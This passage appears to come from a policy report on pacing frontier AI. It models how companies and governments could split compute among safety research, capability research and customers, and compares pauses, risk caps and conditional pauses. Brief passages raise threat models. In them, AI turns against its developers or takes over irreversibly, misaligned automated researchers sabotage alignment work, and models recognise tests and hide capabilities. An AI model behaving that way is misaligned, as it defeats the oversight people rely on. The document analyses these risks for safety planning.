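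Safety currently gets a small share of computing power. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, according to figures Gan collected. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

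### Dangerous models and dangerous steps

The model includes two sources of danger. An AI in use can turn against its developers on any day, so this danger adds up with every month the company runs it. Training a stronger AI is also dangerous, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. That danger adds up with each step in capability, however long the step takes. Gan compares the two to the dangers of climbing a mountain, where cold and thin air threaten climbers each day they spend high up, but the risk of a fall depends on how far they climb.

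A company that takes twice as long to make the same progress therefore spends twice as long exposed to each model and still has to take all the same steps. Going slower helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the extra time. In the model,

risk per month = (risk from the current model + risk per step × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the risk from every later model.

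No one has measured how much S increases with each month of research. Amodei thinks safety researchers get much more done now that they can work with today's models, but Gan points out that a regulator needs a number.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a worked example of the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation reduces that chance to about 40%. The forecasters offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of alignment.

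Gan assumes that this regulation does as much good as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research must be for such a pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. This gives the 8.3% a month in Section 3. The results below express safety productivity as a multiple of that figure, and they depend on the forecasters' judgements.

The company starts with 50% of its chips in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its computing power doubles every six months. Half of what it usually learns about safety comes from things like watching models in use, which need no dedicated chips. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of the chips. Moving every chip into safety research, a 20-fold increase, therefore makes the company learn about safety only 2.7 times as fast.

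### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

Suppose a government wants to promise to limit the risk of catastrophe in any month, and to ensure that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan sets the monthly risk limit at about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.8% in total.

The deadline represents foreign competition. The AI Futures Project thinks China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The model includes the rival only as this deadline, so the rival never speeds up or slows down in response, and the model leaves out the danger from the rival's own systems.

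A short calculation shows when the government cannot keep both promises. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model for one month would carry a 94% chance of catastrophe. In the formula's units, that is a risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. Reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings, since five halvings divide a risk by 32 and six divide it by 64. With all its chips on safety research, the company would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months available, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay.

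That leaves time to spare, but only if safety research is productive enough. Its productivity must be at least 0.57 times the fitted value (17.2 months divided by 30 months). At half the fitted value, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no plan could fulfill both promises.

The safety productivity the company needs depends heavily on the length of the US lead. If the lead allowed only six months of delay, the company would have 24 months and would need a productivity of at least 0.72 to meet the same ceiling. Amodei has suggested that slowing down could give safety work another year or two. With two years of delay, 0.41 might be enough.

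A longer takeoff would lower the minimum only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50 if development at full speed took 36 months. Whether the risk at full speed is 75% or 25% doesn't matter either, provided the government lowers the ceiling in proportion. If it kept the original ceiling when the risk was lower, its promise would be much easier to keep.

### Learning first, then catching up

The calculation is too generous because it assumes every chip goes to safety research for the whole 30 months, which leaves none for developing the final model. Gan therefore proposes a plan that does both, called *learn-then-replay*.

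For the first 12 months, the company uses all its chips for safety research and makes no progress in capability. It then does the capability research it would have done at full speed, on the same schedule but a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so this research needs only 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%. The other 87.5% can stay in safety research until development finishes in month 30.

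This plan keeps both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. The threshold is 0.69 rather than 0.57 mainly because the company takes its last steps at full speed, which doubles the risk at the end and requires one more halving. If safety productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, the paper neither finds a plan that works nor rules one out.

At a safety productivity of exactly 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% figure assumes the higher, fitted productivity, so it understates the full-speed risk at 0.69.

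In return, customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The loss is this small only because computing power grows so fast that the last years account for most of the total. Customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months, and it is hard to see how a company could pay for its chips during that time.

A government could ask for less if it had evidence ruling out any safety productivity below the fitted value. The company could then spend 7.5 months learning before giving 39% of its chips to customers, 40% to safety and 21% to capability research. Customers would lose about half of the first two years' services, but only 4.1% over five years. The chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity would again be about 8%. Measuring how well safety research works would therefore benefit customers too.

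The plan also works only if early lessons remain useful for much stronger models. If half the knowledge loses its value by the end, learn-then-replay requires a safety productivity of 1.07, so it would fail even at the fitted value. The plan therefore depends on the optimists being right in the dispute described in Section 5, about how much we can learn from today's models about superhuman ones.

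A monthly ceiling also protects less than it seems to, because risk accumulates. A company that stayed just under this ceiling for 30 months would face a 77% total chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does far better because its risk is well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk would address the problem more directly, though the same shortage of time would remain.

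### What a year of delay buys

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to slow AI companies down, and suggests starting with the simplest:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their best models, for example because the government requires them to use all their chips to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.
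- **A limit on AI researchers.** Companies may use an AI model in their own AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk, which must stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

The group thinks a risk cap would be ideal but the hardest option to run well. It admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk to permit. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, even though such a failure would be far less serious.

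Gan estimates how much each approach would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe if it used a full year of delay. The table shows the reductions in percentage points. A minus sign means the approach would make catastrophe more likely.

| Rule | Fitted safety productivity | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 58.6 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with capability chips moved to safety | 54.8 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
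| Pause, with all chips serving customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −20.8 | −24.5 |
| Only older models used in AI research | 6.8 | −6.4 | −12.1 |

A year-long pause leaves a risk of about 20% if the company moves its capability chips to safety research, and about 63% if it uses all its chips to serve customers. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the research. However, a pause without safety research is easier to enforce, because inspectors don't have to distinguish safety work from capability work. The AI Futures Project sees this kind of pause as a stopgap and would add safety research if it could solve the problem of telling the two apart.

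Even a pause in which researchers learn nothing could help a little. Section 3's claim that such a pause would only add risk is true if the company afterwards continues at its old pace. But if its computing power keeps growing during the pause, it can then move through the later, more dangerous models faster and spend less time exposed to each. In Gan's scenario, this effect makes a 12-month pause at the start worth 4.7 points. A pause that starts after about month 13 does harm, because the model in use during the pause is already too dangerous.

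This is the hardware overhang that Belrose worried about (Section 7), except that here it helps. The result depends on a step being no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. If hurrying leads to more mistakes, the rush after a pause could cancel the gain.

A pause that includes safety research also works best at the start of the scenario. A 12-month pause then removes 60 points of risk if the company returns to its old path afterward. This is compatible with the reasons for pausing late in Sections 4 and 7, because the scenario starts only once AI can fully automate software engineering. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave median dates for that milestone between 2027 and 2030.

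Waiting longer to pause makes sense if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons also fade. If safety productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in month 9 and removes 48 points. Even in this case, a pause at the start removes 45.

The risk ceiling performs badly in the table because Gan assumes that companies do nothing until they reach it and then slow down just enough to stay under it. By then the models in use are dangerous, and if safety research is weak, the extra months add more risk than they remove. A company could instead meet the same ceiling by learn-then-replay, which leaves a risk of only 2% at the fitted productivity. A regulator who sets a ceiling should therefore also care about what companies do before they reach it.

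The AI Futures Project prefers a risk cap to minimum shares partly because a cap would slow companies down late, when AI systems can do more of the safety research. The model gives this some support. If safety productivity triples over the period, the risk cap removes 65 points and minimum shares remove 63. The choice between the two rules depends heavily on how much stronger models help with safety research, which Section 9 discusses.

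### Amodei's speed limit

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November: testing, outside evaluators, a speed limit, risk assessments and pacing the frontier. The first three were mentioned in Section 1. Amodei's plan would give the evaluators access like that of employees and let the government block risky training.

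Under the speed limit, which resembles the rule about older models, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days (Section 1). Both are much shorter than the nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. In Gan's scenario, the rule about older models needs a lag of 21 months to use up a full year of delay. Even with that lag, it removes only 6.8 points of risk, and it does harm if safety research is half as productive as the fitted value.

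Amodei's speed limit would probably achieve little if its only benefit were slower progress. But the AI Futures Project gives another reason for such rules, which the model leaves out: they delay when a misaligned AI could sabotage safety research or align its successor with its own goals. Two or three months of testing might be enough to catch such an AI, so the rule should be judged mainly by how good the tests are.

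### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

A company can do more safety work without delaying new capabilities if it takes the chips from serving customers rather than from development. Gan compares these two sources by limiting how much customers can lose, either because they get fewer chips or because better models reach them later. In the main case, the limit is 11.5% of the value of the services they would receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

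Within this limit, the company can raise safety's share from 5% to about 15% by cutting the customers' share from 45% to 35%. That reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the company does most of the safety work early, it can reduce the risk to 51% for the same loss to customers. Safety's share then starts at more than a third of the chips and falls to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its final level. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less from early cuts because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

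If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. Letting the company slow capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point in either case.

A 51% risk is still terrible, though, and reducing it much further takes a larger sacrifice. Suppose customers could lose 69% of their services during the period. A plan that takes chips only from customers then leaves a risk of 30%, while one that also slows capability research leaves 21%, with a delay of less than three months. Because of the diminishing returns described in Section 2, each chip customers keep is worth more to them as they lose others, so it becomes better to take some from capability research too.

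Whether it is better to take the next chip for safety research from capability research or from customers depends on what happens when development is finished. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous step, so moving a chip from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than moving one from customers. But it also delays the end of capability research, when its chips become available to customers.

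In the model, the value of services rises with the square root of the customers' computing power. Under the constant plan with 15% of chips in safety, customers have 35.2% of the chips. If their share jumps to 95% at the end, the value of their services rises by 64%, because √(0.95/0.352) is about 1.64. Every month of delay then loses a lot of value, so the chips for safety should come from customers. But the company may be unable to use the freed chips for customers, perhaps because it built them into data centres designed for training. If the customers' share only returns to 45%, the value rises by 13%, and chips should come from capability research as well. The two sources are equally good when the value rises by 34%, which happens if the customers' final share is 63.5%.

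This threshold depends heavily on assumptions that are hard to check. If the value of services rises with the fourth root of computing power, the threshold exceeds 100%, and it is always better to take computing power from capability research. If the exponent is three quarters instead, the threshold falls to 43%, and the computing power should come from customer services even if customers can never use the freed chips.

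The best choice also depends on the current split. If more than 64% of a company's computing power already goes to capability research, taking a little away barely delays anything, so the company should take it from there however it uses the freed chips. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research to free computing power for extra safety work. That may be right, but the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

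The comparison also leaves out a company's wish to stay ahead, which would make it prefer to take the chips from customers. Other models include competition between companies. In the one Gan considers closest, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), rival firms choose only once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. That model has no customers to take chips from.

### Committing before the productivity is known

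A regulator would have to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests how much this ignorance matters, using 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is weaker or stronger than expected. In others, knowledge fades, danger continues after development ends, or safety research also makes AI more capable. The regulator chooses one fixed division of chips for all 13 by minimax regret, the rule from Section 2.

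In the ten versions where safety research does not advance capabilities, the regulator would do hardly any better by knowing which version is true. With the 11.5% limit on lost services, the risk under the fixed division is within 0.15 percentage points of the risk under the best constant division for each version. With larger limits, the gap is at most 0.28 points.

This is consistent with the finding that safety productivity decides whether a government can keep its promises. Productivity can greatly change how dangerous the outcome is without changing the best way to divide a given budget, much as difficulty did in Section 3. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the fixed division leaves a 97% risk of catastrophe, and a fully informed regulator with the same budget could do no better. Learning that safety research is this weak would be a reason to accept a longer delay or a bigger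 loss of services, but not to divide the same budget differently.

Ignorance can add more risk if safety research also speeds up AI. In three of the versions, a chip in safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as a chip in capability research. The fixed division can then leave the risk up to 5.9 points higher than an informed choice would. This spillover gives customers better models sooner, so a regulator who knew about it could move more chips from customers to safety without exceeding the limit on customers' losses. If freed chips can serve customers, knowing in advance whether the spillover exists would remove the whole 5.9 points, while knowing only whether safety research is weak would remove none of it.

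The safety work still helps despite spillovers, at least of this size. In Gan's comparison of rules, spillovers reduce the benefit of a year-long pause with safety research from 55 points to 49.

A regulator may not have to commit to fixed shares. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies limits that adapt as people learn about a technology's dangers and, according to Gan, finds that an adaptive limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. Computing power suits this approach because companies can reassign chips quickly, as noted in Section 1, but the evidence still has to arrive early enough for a change to help.

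Any such rule needs a way to stop companies from labelling capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results of the safety work that counts towards their minimum share, along with most of the code. A company that used that computing power for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code and methods out of the experiments, which would make the research less relevant to their strongest systems. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% and raising it to 25% if the rule seems to work.

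Current commitments fall well short of this. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models but, as Gan notes, did not set aside any computing power for safety research. Companies may not have the records an auditor would need. Anthropic says it plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6% figure for safety came from best-effort labels.

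## Does the split change when AI systems do the research?

The formula in Section 3 counts human researchers, who take years to train. If AI systems could do the same work, a company could add the equivalent of thousands of researchers as soon as it had the chips. Carlsmith considers this very important because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. The effect on the split depends on what limits research once labour is plentiful.

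### How much research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude grade how far AI had automated them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

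*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, reports how often AI agents succeed at the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents may have improved, or researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over. Results also vary by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models.

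All these figures describe AI research in general. Alignment research may be harder to automate because its results are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, gives success rates only for tasks whose outcome the company could determine. Nobody can yet determine whether an alignment method will work on a superhuman system. Even among the tasks OpenAI could score, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in.

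Research done by AI can require a lot of checking, even in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Arguments that a future system will be safe are harder to check, because they usually can't be verified line by line or by computer, as a mathematical proof can.

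### What becomes scarce

Suppose each alignment project builds on the one before and takes ten weeks. Researchers spend five weeks thinking and writing code, three waiting for experiments to run, and two checking the results. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, a project takes 5.5 weeks, and research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, research would only double in speed.

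Estimates of this effect for AI research as a whole differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers' labour would have to be about 5 times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. It cites an estimate of about 8 times from the AI Futures Project's model, while Anthropic's estimate implies something like 40 times. The ten-week example is closest to Anthropic's figure, since in that example labour 40 times as fast would make research 1.95 times as fast.

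METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

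At first, making labour 1% faster in the ten-week example speeds up research by about 0.5%, matching the exponent on researchers in Section 3. After AI has made labour ten times as fast, another 1% speeds up research by only 0.09%. If alignment money could buy only labour, restraint's best share would rise from 17% to 52%, using Section 3's lower value for how strongly time responds to spending (c = 0.1).

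But alignment money can also buy chips. If doubling the number of chips halves the wait for experiments, 1% more chips speeds up research by about 0.55%. If alignment money went to chips, restraint's share would be 15%, slightly lower than before AI did any of the work. So cheap AI labour is a reason to shift money towards restraint only if money can't buy whatever has become scarce. Money can't easily buy a year's experience of watching a model in use, or experts who can tell a sound alignment result from one that is merely plausible.

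People disagree about how much a shortage of chips will limit alignment research. IT之家 reports that, according to Anthropic, safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak thinks the field needs ways to use large amounts of computing power to improve honesty, monitoring and obedience to instructions. He expects AI to help with the experiments, but not to be a "magic bullet".

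Slowing AI frees chips, but companies won't necessarily use them for alignment. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's September report, the chips allocated to training Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but training of other models used about 85% of the freed chips. A slowdown meant to help alignment therefore needs a rule for where the chips go.

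### A month now or a month later

Suppose alignment research makes 1 unit of progress a month today and will make 5 a month once AI systems do most of it. Delaying AI development by a month now adds a month of research at today's pace, or 1 unit of progress. The same delay at the later stage adds 5.

That advantage depends on whether the AI researchers can be trusted. Let q be the chance that they are misaligned and nobody notices. If misaligned researchers would produce worthless work, a late month adds 5(1 − q) units on average, which beats a month now as long as q is below 80%. If they would sabotage the research, so that each apparent unit of progress was actually a unit lost, a late month adds 5(1 − 2q) units on average and beats a month now only if q is below 40%.

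Rivals could also cancel the advantage of pausing late, because AI that speeds up alignment research may speed up their work too. By Epoch AI's best guess in Section 4, a rival with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a year. A pause today could therefore last a year and add 12 units. If AI made the rival's algorithms improve five times as fast, the rival would catch up in 2.4 months, and a late pause of that length would also add 12 units. When a pause can last only as long as the lead, pausing late is better only if AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up rivals.

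A leading developer doesn't always have to choose between pausing early and pausing late. If its rivals advance mostly by copying it, they slow down when it does, so an early pause uses up little of its lead. If it plans to hand the research over to AI systems after a late pause, it shouldn't use up its whole lead on that pause, because those systems will need time to make their successors safe before a less careful developer overtakes them.

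Waiting for stronger models stops being worthwhile when people can no longer check all the research the models produce. Suppose a stronger model could produce 20 units of research a month, but people could check only 5. If nobody is willing to rely on unchecked work, the stronger model adds danger but no usable progress. The best time to pause is probably when AI systems are just capable enough to do most alignment research. If methods for containing a misaligned model might fail before then, the leader should stop sooner.

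Some alignment work has to come before the pause because it determines whether the AI researchers will be useful. A six-month pause at the later stage would produce 30 units if they can be trusted and, we assume, nothing if they can't. Raising the chance that they can be trusted from 50% to 60% would then add 3 units on average, as much as three months of today's research. Carlsmith considers making automated alignment researchers safe especially worth the effort, even for people who expect alignment to be difficult.

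Barak disagrees with some people's argument that current models are already aligned well enough to take over the research. Barak also argues that waiting for AI to solve alignment is too risky, because companies will meanwhile keep using AI for higher-stakes work, including research on AI capabilities.

### Conditional pauses

Under a *conditional pause*, developers stop when their models reach a specified level of ability or danger, and continue only once they can show they have dealt with the risk. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a version of this in November. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, in which each lab would adopt "common limits" on its models and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

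Pachocki would base the limits partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in response, but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore make a model much better at AI research without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

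The main advantage of a conditional pause is that researchers would have stronger models to study and work with. It may also last longer, since evidence of danger should make people more willing to stop. It is also easier to agree on, because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing, and most people accept that developers shouldn't build a system that would clearly be very dangerous.

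An unconditional pause that starts earlier is simpler. A ban on training runs above a certain size is easy to explain and leaves less room for companies to game the tests. It also starts while models are still too weak to do much damage. Carlsmith's worry about biological weapons, from Section 4, is another reason to pause early. If AI makes the world more dangerous as it improves, a year of waiting is safer at today's level of AI than at a later one.

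A trigger can also fail. Suppose a late pause leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe if the trigger works and 40% if everyone misses it, while an early pause leaves 25%. The late pause is better if the chance of missing the trigger is below 50%. That chance is higher if the tests are poor, or if models can recognise them and hide what they can do.

Barak doubts that any pause is feasible, or that governments would use the time wisely, given how easily they fail to act. A conditional pause partly answers this, because governments and companies can decide in advance what has to happen before development resumes. But even a late pause depends on preparing the means of pausing early, as Section 5 explained.

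### AI labour for restraint

AI systems could do some of this preparation. They could design chips that report how they are used, search for secret data centres, or forecast how close a rival is to a dangerous system. They could also draft treaty terms and look for compromises both sides might accept. Much of this work is easier to check than alignment research. For example, one team can test a detection method by trying to hide a training run while another team uses the method to look for it.

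AI inspectors might also ease distrust between the US and China. An inspector could examine a country's most sensitive systems and report only whether the country was keeping to the agreement. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted verification might let countries approve each other's next steps without sharing all their secrets, though he isn't sure it would work. Both countries would have to trust the inspector, and a misaligned one could let a dangerous project through.

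Cheaper verification could add a lot of time for alignment research. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, halving the cost of monitoring made the agreement last about 13 months longer. At 5 units of alignment progress a month, that would add about 65 units.

Even so, Carlsmith expects restraint to make less use of AI labour than alignment research does. He calls restraint "an especially political problem", one that depends mainly on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. Suppose a treaty takes three years, with nine months spent on technical work and the rest on persuasion, bargaining and ratification. Doing the technical work ten times as fast saves about eight months, or 22% of the total. In the ten-week alignment project, the same speedup saved 45%.

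This affects people's effort more than it affects money. If AI can soon write most of the code for alignment experiments but can't persuade legislators, human effort becomes relatively more valuable in politics and in judging whether the AI's research is sound. Someone choosing a career now might therefore lean further towards slowing AI than today's needs suggest. A skilled alignment researcher might do more good by learning to check research done by AI than by changing fields.

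### What the time would be for

How much people need to slow AI depends on what they plan to do with the extra time. By a rough estimate in Section 5, at least 40,000 person-years of alignment work might remain. That figure comes from a personal guess, but it is useful for comparing the options.

| Use of the time | How long it might take | What restraint would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Human alignment research | Nearly 70 years with 600 people, or 7 with 6,000 | Access to models for study |
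| Automated alignment research | Nearly 7 years at 10 times today's pace, or 8 months at 100 times | Strong models and many chips |
| Biological enhancement | More than a decade | Little or no advanced AI |
| Brain emulation | Perhaps 3–5 years with powerful AI and a vast budget, and much longer without | Strong models and many chips |

Human research alone would require either a pause lasting decades or a far larger field. Automated research best fits a pause of a few years, which is about as long as Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could sustain one. But to finish 40,000 person-years of work in a three-year pause, alignment research would have to go about 22 times as fast as it does with 600 people, far more than the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured for AI development at Anthropic. If experiments and checking keep the gain from AI small, even automated research could need a very long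 pause.

Even if AI sped up the early biology, the human enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares favour would still be slow, for the reasons in Section 4. Carlsmith points out that some reasons to fear power-seeking AI also apply to enhanced humans.

*Whole brain emulation*, the computer copy of a brain mentioned in Section 4, would have to preserve how a person thinks and what they care about. The copies could work quickly and in large numbers, like AI systems that do research, and people might trust the copies more. Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the technology, so a much bigger effort could make a large difference. The 3–5 year figure is a very uncertain guess, which assumes that powerful AI does much of the work and that spending may reach trillions of dollars.

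Brain emulation might appeal to people who doubt that AI can be trusted with alignment research. However, Carlsmith expects it to take longer than building capable AI researchers, because experiments on real brains are slow. As a middle course, neuroscience may help developers build AI systems that think more like people and have less alien motives.

These plans also need different kinds of pause. A complete shutdown would suit people who want to wait for biological enhancement, but it would prevent automated alignment research and make emulation much slower. A pause that relies on AI systems to do the research has to leave companies with powerful models and the chips to run them, which makes cheating easier because a company could secretly use them to build a more capable system.
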